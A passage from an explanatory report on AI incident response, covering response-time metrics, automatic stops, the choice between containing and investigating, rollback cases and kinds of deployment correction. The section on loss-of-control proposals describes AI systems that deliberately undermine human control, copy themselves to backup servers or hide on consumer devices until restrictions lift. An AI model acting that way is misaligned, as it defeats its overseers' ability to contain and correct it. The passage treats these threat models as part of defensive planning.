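Asking responders for facts instead of ratings should reduce the disagreement. Each responder may interpret a 1-to-10 severity scale differently, but a colleague can check how many customers were affected in the last hour or whether there is a working backup. CISA's tree partly takes this approach, but it has no "unknown" option. When evidence is missing, analysts choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events. A team facing a new kind of AI failure may not have a reliable history to draw on, so it should record a range, as it would for a doubling time.

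Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends adding types of harm specific to AI, but warns that longer lists make triage more complex and can confuse undertrained staff. Two responders could test a list by independently scoring the same ten past incidents. If their rankings differ widely, the team should rewrite the questions before relying on the scores. The team can also do what Sax and colleagues did, which was to return to closed incidents, replace the first estimates with what actually happened, and calculate how much harm a better order would have prevented.

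## Setting response times and automatic stops

Ranking an incident first doesn't help if the team contains it too late. The response delay is the time from the start of an incident to effective containment. It consists of the time taken to detect the incident, decide what to do and act. A team that knows roughly how long each part takes can compare the total with the time-to-harm before an incident occurs and identify the systems its staff can't protect in time.

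### Comparing the delay with the time-to-harm

Suppose a company's AI agent pays invoices in batches, and a fraudster gets false invoices into the queue 20 minutes before the next batch leaves. A monitor takes two minutes to flag them. The engineer on duty takes 40 minutes to read the alert and get a manager's approval, then three minutes to revoke the agent's access to the bank account. The response takes 45 minutes, so the money leaves 25 minutes before the access ends. If the staff decided twice as fast, the response would take 25 minutes, which is still too slow. If managers had approved the stop in advance, the alert could revoke the access automatically, and the response would take five minutes.

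An automatic stop wouldn't help if the company noticed false invoices only during an evening check, hours after paying them. The company would need a faster check, or a rule that holds payments to new accounts until the next day.

| Time-to-harm | What the team needs |
|---|---|
| Longer than detecting, deciding and acting together | Staff who decide case by case |
| Shorter than that total, but longer than detecting and acting | A stop that managers authorise in advance |
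| Shorter than detecting and acting | Faster detection, or a delay or cap on the action itself |

The comparison should use the delay on a bad night, not the average delay. In Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), a report on 661 cases the security company handled, attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours. Those hours make up about 70% of the week, so attackers seem to prefer them.

Deciding how to respond to an attack can take much longer than detecting it. In September 2026, intruders broke into the ticketing system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer-run nonprofit, and AI agents carried out the rest of the attack. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports that DIVD took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount its first response and another nine hours to contain it. Instant detection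 would have saved 19 minutes out of about 28 hours. The team spent the 19 hours developing a containment plan, and the volunteers had to assemble in person. Permission to disconnect the server at the first alert might have removed most of that delay.

### How fast intruders move and how late defenders notice

Cybersecurity companies publish a lot of data on these delays. One common measure is breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to reach a second machine after first gaining access to a network. CrowdStrike (2026), which introduced the measure, put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. The average in its 2018 report was almost two hours.

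CrowdStrike's old "1-10-60" rule was to detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in ten and remediate it in 60. That allows at least an hour, about twice the average breakout time, and a senior executive told Columbus that the rule is "kind of dead". The company is also moving away from breakout time, because AI agents work too fast for it to be a very useful measure. It estimates that they issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a person. Its executives haven't agreed on a replacement.

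Dwell time is how long an intruder goes unnoticed. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident response business, puts the median at 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. In espionage cases, the median was 122 days. In 48% of investigations, the victim first heard of the intrusion from an outsider, and in 14% that outsider was the attacker.

Sophos found a median dwell time of three days. Attackers who stole data did so about 79 hours into the attack, less than two hours before anyone detected them. If an attack matched both figures, detecting it two hours earlier would have given defenders a chance to prevent the theft, but they would still have needed time to decide and act.

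Sources differ even more on the time between a software flaw's announcement and its exploitation. In *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant's average is negative, meaning that attacks begin before a fix exists. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from the security company Rapid7. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses a list of exploited flaws kept by another company, VulnCheck.

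| Source | Clock starts | Result | Flaws counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Release of a fix | Mean of −7 days | Flaws that Mandiant studied in 2025 |
| Pogorelec | Public disclosure | Average of 3 days | 43 newly exploited serious flaws, July to September 2026 |
| Garrity | Publication of the flaw | Median of 80 days | 495 flaws added to the list, January to June 2026 |
| Sophos | Release of an advisory or fix | Median of 322 days | Flaws that attackers used in 52 customers' cases |

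These figures are compatible because they measure different things. A few flaws that attackers exploited in secret for months can make a mean negative while barely changing a median. Sophos measured when an attacker used a flaw on a particular customer, which may be long after its first use anywhere. More than two thirds of its 52 cases involved the same flaw in one brand of firewall.

Garrity's most useful figure for setting response times may be that attackers exploited 23% of the listed flaws on or before the day they were published. Even an instant response to the announcement would have been too late to prevent the first attacks on those flaws. But the list includes only flaws that someone exploited, and most published flaws are never added to it.

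Most of this data comes from companies' own cases, and the results are affected by the mix of customers and by changes in method. At Sophos, the median dwell time was two days for customers whose systems it already monitored and five for those who called its incident response team. Mandiant attributes its rise from 11 to 14 days largely to more long-running espionage and cases of North Koreans posing as remote IT workers, so the rise doesn't show that defenders in general became slower. In its August 2026 threat report, CrowdStrike began counting automated attacks as well as those a person conducts by hand, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026).

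These companies also sell protection against fast attacks, which gives them a reason to emphasise speed, though not all of them do. Sophos confirmed only one attacker's use of generative AI in its cases up to October 2025, and Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter of 2026. A team should use the vendors' figures as a range to plan for, and replace them with its own measurements as soon as it has some.

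### The 7-1-7 target for outbreaks

Public health has a simple standard for response times. The 7-1-7 target, which Frieden and colleagues proposed in 2021, gives a country seven days to detect an outbreak after it emerges, one day to notify the responsible health authority and seven more to complete the early response. That response has seven parts:

- starting an investigation
- assessing the risk
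- confirming the cause in a laboratory
- treating patients and controlling infection in health facilities
- starting countermeasures in affected communities
- informing the public
- setting up coordination

In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) worked with officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda to reconstruct the dates of 41 public health events from 2018 to 2022. The countries met the detection target in 54% of events, the notification target in 71%, the response target in 49%, and all three in 27%.

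The delays had different causes at each stage. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers didn't suspect the disease, and most detection problems arose in clinics and communities. Delays in notification and response arose most often in local and regional health offices. Countries started responding within a day in 80% of events, but took a median of eight days to finish all the early actions. They detected outbreaks from food or water in a median of one day but took a median of 17 days to complete the response, so faster detection alone would have helped little.

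Officials chose the events instead of sampling them at random, and needed enough records to date each step, so the percentages may not represent all outbreaks in the five countries. But a larger analysis, the 7-1-7 Alliance's *From 18 countries to yours* (2025), found similar results. Of its 148 outbreaks, 28% met the full target. Response was again the weakest stage, partly because delays in early steps hold up later ones. For example, a health office still waiting for a laboratory result may not know which vaccine to send.

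Having a target may also improve the records. In South Sudan, only nine of the 25 outbreaks before the country adopted 7-1-7 had the dates needed to assess them, compared with all nine outbreaks afterwards, according to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection*. The numbers are small, and older records are often less complete anyway.

### An equivalent for AI incidents

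An AI version of 7-1-7 would record when each stage began and ended. It should count notification separately from the rest of the deciding stage, because an alert can wait for hours in the wrong inbox. Here is how the insurer might have timed its chatbot leak:

| Stage | Starts | Ends | Chatbot leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | First harmful output or action, according to the logs | Anyone records the problem, even as a complaint | 70 minutes |
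| Notify | Someone records the problem | A person with authority to stop the system learns of it | 210 minutes |
| Decide | That person learns of it | That person orders a stop | 30 minutes |
| Act | The order | A test confirms that the harm has stopped | 5 minutes |

The total is five and a quarter hours. The chatbot exposes five people's records an hour, or about 26 people's in that time. Cutting notification to ten minutes would protect about 17 of them, while a faster off switch would protect almost nobody. Without separate timings, the insurer might have spent its money on the switch.

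Bochner and colleagues similarly count an event as detected when any source first records it, whether or not anyone acts on the record. This rule prevents an organisation from hiding a slow complaints desk by starting the clock only when its security team learns of the incident. Unlike 7-1-7, which measures only whether officials completed the early actions, the last stage should also measure whether those actions contained the harm.

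One set of response times can't suit every AI system. The invoice agent needs a total response time under 20 minutes, while a model that ranks job applications might reasonably have a day. Each operator could set a limit for each system based on its time-to-harm, then report how often it met the limit. Operators can also test the acting stage before any incident. Columbus describes "agent revocation time", or how quickly a security team can shut down its own agents. A team could measure this in a monthly drill.

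These measures would leave out incidents that nobody detects, so an operator with poor monitoring could score very well on them unless it also checks random samples of past activity.

### Trading halts and reactor shutdowns

Stock exchanges and nuclear plants have long used automatic stops. Each needs a trigger, a scope, a duration and a condition for restarting, and an AI operator would have to choose the same four things:

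| | US market-wide trading halt | Emergency reactor shutdown (SCRAM) | Possible stop for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The S&P 500 index falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | A reading such as power or pressure passes a set limit | The agent schedules over $10,000 for new accounts within ten minutes |
| Scope | All US stock trading | The chain reaction in one reactor | The agent's permission to pay, but not to read invoices |
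| Duration | Usually 15 minutes, or the rest of the day at 20% | Until operators restart the reactor | Until a named manager lifts it |
| Restart | Automatic, after the set time | After operators find the cause and check that the reactor is safe | After engineers find the cause, with a low payment limit at first |

A trading halt can end on a timer because usually nothing needs repair, and the pause gives traders time to read the news. A reactor that has shut down may have a broken pump or valve, so restarting it automatically after 15 minutes would be reckless. Most AI faults are more like the broken pump, since an agent with a false instruction in its memory will follow it again after a pause. A timed halt makes more sense when several agents have caused each other to escalate, for example by repeatedly outbidding one another, although the escalation can start again.

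Stopping the source may not stop all the harm. The operating reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically when the 2011 earthquake struck, but their fuel kept producing heat, and three reactors melted down after the tsunami cut off the power for cooling. Similarly, revoking an AI purchasing agent's access does not cancel the orders it has already sent, so an automatic stop should also alert someone to cancel them.

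### Proposals for AI that escapes control

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) applies automatic stops to the most extreme incidents, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. No response plan will help when regaining control is impossible, so Gruetzemacher recommends investing beforehand in safeguards that keep control recoverable. The response plan covers the costly cases and divides them into two types.

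Accidental loss of control happens without any system trying to escape. Many agents might, for example, compete for computing power so quickly that people can't intervene. For these cases, Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit-breakers that would separate the systems, give people time to investigate and be easy to reset. In adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately undermines human control and adapts to the response. Officials would then authorise increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

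Both approaches have three classes, according to how much infrastructure the response disrupts:

| Class | Circuit-breakers for accidental cases | Authorised escalation for adversarial cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant limits on critical infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures |
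| 1: significant limits | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, emergency controls on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an internationally coordinated response |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

Gruetzemacher considers circuit-breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm could be catastrophic, but allows them with extreme thresholds if people might otherwise lose the ability to respond at all.

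This scheme's weak point is that responders have to know which type of incident they face, and Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover detection or verification. An agent that copies itself to another server may be following a badly written backup instruction or trying to escape, and the logs may look the same in both cases for the first hour. According to Gruetzemacher, a capable system that breaks free is also still vulnerable for a short period before it spreads to backup locations. Seeking approval from progressively higher officials could easily use up that period.

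Time-to-harm is therefore a better basis than the system's intent for deciding whether to authorise a stop in advance. An operator could automatically cut off a single agent or server in both types of case and leave larger shutdowns to people. Class 0 mostly allows this already, since isolating one system is a small step whatever the cause.

Gruetzemacher suggests moving to a higher class when the incident has caused about as much damage as the stronger response would. This rule keeps the response in proportion, but it should count preventable harm instead of damage so far. Suppose a network shutdown would cost $1 billion, and an incident has done $100 million of damage, a total that doubles every hour. Waiting for the damage to reach $1 billion would take over three hours and add $900 million in losses.

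In 2025, researchers at RAND, a US research institute, studied how to organise for AI emergencies. According to Gruetzemacher, Somani and colleagues proposed a preparedness framework that emphasises organisational readiness and coordination between the parties involved, while Boudreaux and colleagues outlined the institutions and governance that planning would require. Vermeer, also at RAND, examined technical ways to stop an AI system worldwide and found that shutting down the entire global internet would be particularly difficult.

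Gruetzemacher's circuit-breakers remove the need for a decision during an incident, while RAND's preparations could speed up human decisions by settling beforehand who talks to whom. Such preparations are still necessary for every stop that is too large to automate. There is no evidence for either approach from a real loss of control on this scale. There does seem to be demand for such plans. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third among the most cost-effective ways to improve AI security.

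### Objections to automatic stops

**False triggers.** An automatic trigger risks a mistaken stop at every check, while a person weighs that risk only once per incident. A monitor that checks once a minute and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks will stop the system about once a week. At $2,000 each, these false stops cost about $105,000 a year, which is more than the trigger saves if it prevents only one $50,000 incident a year.

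Narrowing the stop to hold only payments to new accounts might reduce the cost of each false stop to $100, or about $5,000 a year. Requiring two alarms in a row would make false stops rarer, but it would allow one more minute of harm and wouldn't help if one faulty sensor caused both alarms.

A trigger can also change how people behave. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide trading halt that closed the market early on two of its first four days, and suspended it within a week. Critics argued that traders had rushed to sell before a halt could prevent them from selling.

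Gruetzemacher wants a compromised circuit-breaker to disconnect the system by default. That is sensible for the invoice agent, because suppliers can wait a day, but much less safe for an AI system that balances a power grid or schedules ambulances, where disconnection could kill people. Such a system needs a fallback, such as a simpler program or trained staff, before it gets an automatic stop. Gruetzemacher also says officials are more likely to authorise larger shutdowns if they know that food, medicine and power supplies can withstand them.

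Anyone who knows what triggers an automatic stop may be able to misuse it. A fraudster or competitor could send the invoice agent enough suspicious bills to halt a company's payments on the day its rent is due. This is easier if the agent disconnects by default when its circuit-breaker fails, because an attacker then only has to disable the breaker. A government that can order emergency shutdowns could use that power against a service its critics depend on. Staff may also raise a threshold so high that the stop never interrupts them. An operator can reduce these risks by limiting what each stop shuts down, logging every trigger and requiring two people to change a threshold. Large public shutdowns also need legal limits and outside review.

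**Restarting too soon.** If the invoice agent pays fraudsters for two minutes before each stop, and every stop ends after 15 minutes, the fraud continues for two minutes out of every 17. The stops prevent 88% of the harm but never end the incident. Restarting can also bring back an intruder. Kutscher describes malware on network devices that routinely survives reboots and standard clean-up. In Gruetzemacher's scenario, an adversarial AI system might go further by hiding copies of itself on consumer devices and waiting for the restrictions to end.

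Gruetzemacher therefore recommends removing the threat before lifting containment, then restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis and keeping them there until someone verifies that the threat is gone. In safe mode, the invoice agent could prepare payments, and an employee would release each one. The company could then pay its suppliers without giving the agent access to the bank account.

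## Deciding whether to act before the cause is known

An automatic stop covers only the failures that managers foresaw. For any other suspected incident, someone has to decide whether to contain it immediately or investigate first, sometimes without knowing whether anything is wrong. Immediate containment may shut down a healthy system, while investigating first may let the harm continue for hours.

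Microsoft's responders stop ongoing harm before they look for its cause. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* similarly advises engineers facing a major outage to first make the system work as well as it can, for instance by diverting traffic from a broken cluster of machines. This advice suits a major outage because the failure is obvious. With an AI system, though, the first sign may be one odd output or a monitor's alarm, and many such alarms are false.

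### Comparing the two choices

Suppose an online bank uses an AI agent to approve transfers, and a monitor reports that fraudsters may be tricking it. One in ten of these alarms has turned out to be real. A real fraud would cost the bank $1 million over the next ten hours, at a steady rate, and the bank would recover none of it. Switching the agent off costs $40,000 in lost business. In thousands of dollars, the decision depends on four quantities:

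- *p*, the chance that the incident is real (10%)
- *c*, the cost of containment (40)
- *L*, the unrecoverable harm if nobody acts (1,000)
- *q*, the share of *L* that occurs while the team investigates

If the bank contains now, it pays *c* whether or not the alarm is real. If it investigates first, a false alarm costs it nothing, but a real one costs it *q* × *L* in fraud and then *c* to stop the rest. Acting now is therefore cheaper on average when *c* is less than *p* × (*q* × *L* + *c*), which rearranges to:

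*p* × *q* × *L* > *c* × (1 − *p*)

The left side is the harm that acting now is expected to prevent, and the right side is the expected cost of containing a system that has nothing wrong with it. For the bank, the inequality becomes 100 × *q* > 36, so it should act now only if *q* is above 36%.

| Time to investigate | *q* | Average cost of containing now | Average cost of investigating first | Better choice |
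|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 20% | $40,000 | $24,000 | Investigate |
| 6 hours | 60% | $40,000 | $64,000 | Contain |

The two rows have the same alarm and evidence and differ only in the speed of the investigation. The break-even point is 3.6 hours. A bank with good logs can investigate before acting more often than one without them.

The team should repeat the comparison if the investigation overruns. Suppose two hours pass without an answer, and the engineers now expect to need four more. A real fraud would take another $400,000 in that time, and 10% of that is $40,000, which is more than $36,000. The bank should now contain the incident, although it was right to wait at the start.

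A quick check can also settle whether to contain the incident immediately or investigate first. Suppose a five-minute look at recent transfers finds a suspicious pattern in 90% of real frauds and 10% of false alarms. If the pattern is there, the chance of a real fraud rises from 10% to 50%, and the team should contain immediately whenever *q* is above 4%. If it isn't there, the chance falls to about 1%, and the team should investigate first, however long the investigation takes. Five minutes of a real fraud would cost about $8,300, or $830 on average given the 10% chance of fraud, so the check is well worth making.

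The 10% estimate comes from past alarms and may not hold for a new kind of failure, but it doesn't have to be exact. With a two-hour investigation, the bank should contain now only if the chance is above about 17%, and with a six-hour investigation, only if it is above about 6%. Any estimate between 8% and 15% therefore leads to the same decisions, which are to investigate first in the two-hour case and contain now in the six-hour case.

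### A cheap restriction while the team investigates

The bank could also leave the agent on but hold large transfers to new recipients until the investigation ends. Suppose this costs $5,000 and blocks 80% of any fraud. If the alarm is real, the bank still loses the other 20% during the investigation, and then pays the full $40,000 to switch the agent off.

| Time to investigate | Contain fully now | Investigate only | Restrict and investigate |
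|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $40,000 | $24,000 | $13,000 |
| 6 hours | $40,000 | $64,000 | $21,000 |

The restriction costs the least in both cases. It costs less than only investigating once *q* is above about 6%, which the fraud reaches after 38 minutes. A bank that would wait up to 3.6 hours before switching the agent off should therefore hold the large transfers if it expects the investigation to take as little as an hour.

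If the investigation takes six hours, a restriction that blocks less than about half of the fraud is worse than switching the agent off. The team may not know in advance how much fraud a restriction will block, because fraudsters could switch to small transfers. But it can watch whether suspicious transfers fall after the restriction begins, and switch the agent off if they don't.

### Why keeping options open has value

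Economists worked out much of the theory behind this choice in the 1970s, for decisions about land. In a 1974 paper, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. In Sunstein's retelling, if logging would permanently destroy the forest and the authorities can't yet assess the costs and benefits, it is worth paying something to wait for better information.

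*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the model in two periods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that logging now earns 10 in the first period and 60 in the second. A standing forest earns nothing in the first period and turns out to be worth either 100 or 0 in the second, with equal chances.

A planner who works only with averages values the future forest at 50. That is less than 60, so the planner logs now and expects 70 in total. A planner who expects to learn the forest's value can keep it if it is worth 100 and log it if it is worth 0. Waiting then earns 80 on average, which beats 70. The option value is the difference that learning makes to the second period:

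option value = E[max(forest, logging)] − max(E[forest], E[logging]) = 80 − 60 = 20

E means the average over possible outcomes. Option value is never negative, because someone who chooses after learning the facts can always make the same choice they would have made before. Fisher points out that postponing a decision gains nothing if no new information will arrive.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result by studying a planned ring road around Paris that would have destroyed public forests. He found that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) found strong laboratory support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information will commit themselves less. However,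 laboratory choices are very different from decisions made during an incident in the middle of the night.

The 1974 results apply to all-or-nothing choices, such as logging a forest or leaving it. Economists have disputed whether they extend to choices of degree, such as how tightly to restrict an agent. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue that the results usually do extend, and that the exceptions are special cases that probably matter little in practice.

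During an AI incident, a temporary stop often keeps more options open than waiting does, unlike in the forest example, because it prevents the permanent harm that a leak or a fraud does while the team waits. Sunstein calls this approach "act, then learn". The right side of the rule counts only what containment costs when the alarm is false, and the bank example assumed that this would be the full $40,000. If the bank could switch the agent back on as soon as the investigation cleared it, a false alarm might cost only $10,000. The bank should then contain whenever *q* is above 9%, instead of 36%.

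### Precautions can be irreversible too

The main reply to Arrow, Fisher and Henry, which Sunstein also makes, is that precautions have permanent costs of their own. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes two opposing effects in pollution policy. A society unsure how harmful a pollutant is might emit less today in case the damage is permanent, but it might also spend less on pollution controls today in case they turn out to be a waste of money.

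In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) summarises Kolstad's result that uncertainty may justify either stronger or weaker initial action if even part of the cost of control is unrecoverable. Pindyck himself models a permanent cut in emissions whose whole cost is unrecoverable. In this model, more uncertainty about future damage raises the level of damage at which the cut becomes worthwhile. With a discount rate of 4%, no trend in the damage per unit of pollution and a volatility of 20% a year, that level is twice what an ordinary cost-benefit calculation would give.

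Much of this caution comes from assuming that the policy is permanent. Pindyck also cites an earlier finding by Kolstad that temporary cuts in emissions do better than permanent ones, which favours the bank's temporary hold over retiring the agent. The models describe decades of pollution, so their numbers don't apply to an incident that lasts an afternoon.

*c* should include any permanent loss that containment might cause. If switching off the bank's agent also carried a 1% chance of a $5 million loss, perhaps because a business customer missed a critical payment, *c* would rise from $40,000 to $90,000. The bank should then contain the agent at once only if *q* is above 81%.

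Responders can avoid some permanent losses by disconnecting a compromised agent instead of deleting it. Disconnection stops the agent about as well and preserves its memory for the investigation and for any authority that later asks for evidence.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

So far, the calculation has assumed that containment works. On 1 August 2012, staff at the US stockbroker Knight Capital tried to fix a runaway trading system and made the problem worse. The system used ordinary software, not AI, but it acted faster than its operators could understand what it was doing. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

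In late July, Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had later moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when it had filled an order, but hadn't retested the function. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

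When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in others. It lost over $460 million and later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

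Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight hadn't linked that limit to an automatic stop, and the staff couldn't quickly tell where the trades were coming from.

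Knight's engineers therefore looked for the cause while the system went on trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders that reached those servers then activated Power Peg there too, so the fault spread from one server to all eight. The SEC doesn't estimate how much this added to the loss.

Disconnecting all eight of Knight's servers from the market would have stopped the trading whatever the cause, while removing the new code could help only if that code itself was faulty. It was reasonable to suspect the newest change, and the new code was involved in the failure. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

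Knight Capital lost an average of about $10 million a minute. Even if staff had thought there was only a 50% chance that the trades were a mistake, disconnecting would have been better than investigating for another minute, as long as halting legitimate trades would have cost less than about $10 million. Knight would still have had to sell the shares it had already bought.

The rule can allow for a measure that might not work. If a failed attempt leaves the harm unchanged and the team has to pay for containment again after investigating, *p* becomes the chance that the incident is real and the measure works. Suppose the bank's engineers want to try a repair that also costs $40,000 and has a 50% chance of stopping a real fraud. Then *p* falls from 10% to 5%, and acting first is right only if *q* is above 76%. With a six-hour investigation, the bank should no longer act first. If a failed repair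 would also double the fraud during those six hours, trying it first would cost $102,000 on average, compared with $64,000 for investigating first.

Rolling back on a guess can still be sensible. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that degraded Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. In response to one of them, Anthropic rolled back a change to Claude Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it couldn't reproduce the bug in that model. The earlier software had been running until late August, so Anthropic had recent evidence of how it behaved, whereas Knight's old code had been out of use for nine years.

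Slow and mild harm leaves more time to investigate. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic introduced an instruction that limited the length of Claude's answers, after weeks of tests had found no problem. Broader tests during an investigation into Claude's quality then found a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April (InfoQ, 2026). Four days of slightly worse answers did users some harm, but far less than Knight suffered from four more minutes.

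### GuardedAct: letting software choose when to act

Some engineers want AI to make these decisions because it can propose a repair within seconds. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardedAct, a system that repairs failures in websites made of many small connected services. A language model suggests repairs from a list of five types, and GuardedAct tries each one in a simulated copy of the website. If the repair seems safe enough to reverse, GuardedAct carries it out alone. Otherwise, it asks a person.

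The simulation estimates the repair's blast radius, *B*. For each service within three connections of the one under repair, GuardedAct multiplies the service's share of traffic by the fraction of a simulated minute in which it runs badly, then adds up the results. A service counts as running badly if its slowest responses take over 50% longer or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points. The rollback confidence is then:

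rollback confidence = 1 − (*B* ÷ *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

*B*max is the largest blast radius among the repairs suggested for the same incident. The reversibility score, *r*, runs from 0 to 1 and depends only on the type of repair. Cai and colleagues set its values using 30 past recoveries that people had labelled by hand. By default, GuardedAct acts alone when the confidence is at least 0.6, so each type can have a different blast radius and still pass:

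| Repair | *r* | Largest *B* that passes, as a share of *B*max |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier configuration | 0.90 | Any |
| Limit the rate of requests | 0.45 | 73% |
| Send traffic elsewhere | 0.30 | 57% |
| Drain a service of its work | 0.20 | 50% |
| Restart a service | 0.10 | 44% |

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a sample social network, with five kinds of fault and 100 trials of each. They compared it with a fixed set of rules and with the same language model acting without the simulation.

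| Result | Model acts freely | Fixed rules | Model limited to the five repairs | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered within five minutes | 64% | 66% | 78% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services harmed by the repair | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Average recovery time | 59.6 seconds | 60.0 seconds | 52.6 seconds | 61.4 seconds |
| Repairs referred to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

The simulation took about eight seconds per repair. For most incidents, *q* would be tiny in that time, so checking first is nearly always right. Even at Knight, an eight-second delay would have cost about $1.4 million of the $460 million lost. But recovery took 61 seconds on average, which leaves little time for a person to review a third of the repairs unless they are already at the screen.

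The results for the threshold are also hard to reconcile. Lowering it to 0.3 raised recovery to 94% because GuardedAct referred fewer repairs to people, but the harm rate rose to 12%. Yet removing the threshold cut recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points. No repair can score below 0.10, so a threshold of 0.10 is the same as having none. For both results to hold, recovery would have to fall by more than 20 points between thresholds of 0.3 and 0.1, a range that Cai and colleagues did not test.

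A more basic weakness is that the score compares each repair only with the other suggestions for the same incident, so one terrible suggestion from the language model can make all the others look safe. Suppose a restart in a minor incident has a blast radius of 0.10 and the worst alternative has 0.15. The restart scores 0.40, so GuardedAct refers the decision to a person. In a major incident, a restart has a blast radius of 2 and the worst alternative has 5. This restart scores 0.64 and goes ahead automatically, although it would do twenty times as much damage as the first.

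GuardedAct always gives a return to an earlier configuration a score of at least 0.90, however much damage its simulation predicts. Knight's engineers tried something very similar. The simulation might not have caught their mistake, because it copies the connections between services and their recent behaviour, and Power Peg was old code that nobody knew was still there. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that GuardedAct can act alone on the wrong service if the diagnosis is wrong and the repair looks safe in the simulation.

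The 30 labelled recoveries are also weak evidence for five scores, since an even spread would give only about six per type. If the correct score for returning to an earlier configuration were 0.5 instead of 0.9, GuardedAct would refer the most damaging cases to a person.

An operator could correct part of the problem by dividing *B* by a fixed amount instead of *B*max. A repair with a large blast radius would then score badly regardless of the alternatives. Cai and colleagues already use 50 past incidents to label each blast radius low, medium or high, and an operator could require a person to approve every repair labelled high.

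## Choosing between restriction, rollback, recall and shutdown

A team that has decided to contain an incident still has to choose how much of the system to disable or withdraw. A narrow measure usually causes less disruption than a full shutdown, but it works only if it covers the part causing the harm.

### Five kinds of correction

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, gave developers an early menu of measures for a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. They wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and drew heavily on an earlier list by Shevlane and colleagues. They sort the measures into five kinds, which differ in speed and reach roughly as follows:

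| Kind of correction | How fast it works | Harm it stops | What it leaves in place | How easy it is to lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users, such as blocking accounts or admitting only approved ones | Minutes, once someone has identified the accounts | Misuse by known people | The same ability for everyone else, and for blocked people who open new accounts | Easy |
| Limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour | Minutes | Harm that needs volume, such as mass-produced disinformation | Any harm that takes only one answer | Easy, and possible in steps |
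| Limits on features, such as filtering outputs or reducing an agent's autonomy | Minutes for a switch, weeks for retraining | Harm that depends on the feature | Other features, and requests that get past the filter | Easy for a switch, slow for retraining |
| Limits on uses, such as banning high-stakes applications or cutting off outside tools | Minutes for tools, much longer if customers have to comply with a new policy | Harm in one setting | Customers who hide what they use the model for | Easy for tools, slower if customers have rebuilt their products |
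| Shutdown | Minutes to hours | Everything the model would have done next | Messages already sent, and copies elsewhere | Easy if the developer kept the model, impossible if it destroyed every copy |

The short times apply only if the operator built the control in advance. An operator with no output filter can't add a good one in minutes, and may have to shut down a system that a filter would have contained.

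The best choice depends on how the harm happens. If fraudsters use a model to write 1,000 scam messages an hour, a cap of 50 an hour prevents 95% of them. The same cap would be nearly useless against someone who needs a single set of instructions for making a pathogen. Blocking users works well against a few known fraudsters, but O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer may not be able to identify people who reach its model through another company's app. The developer would then have to block the whole app, including its honest users.

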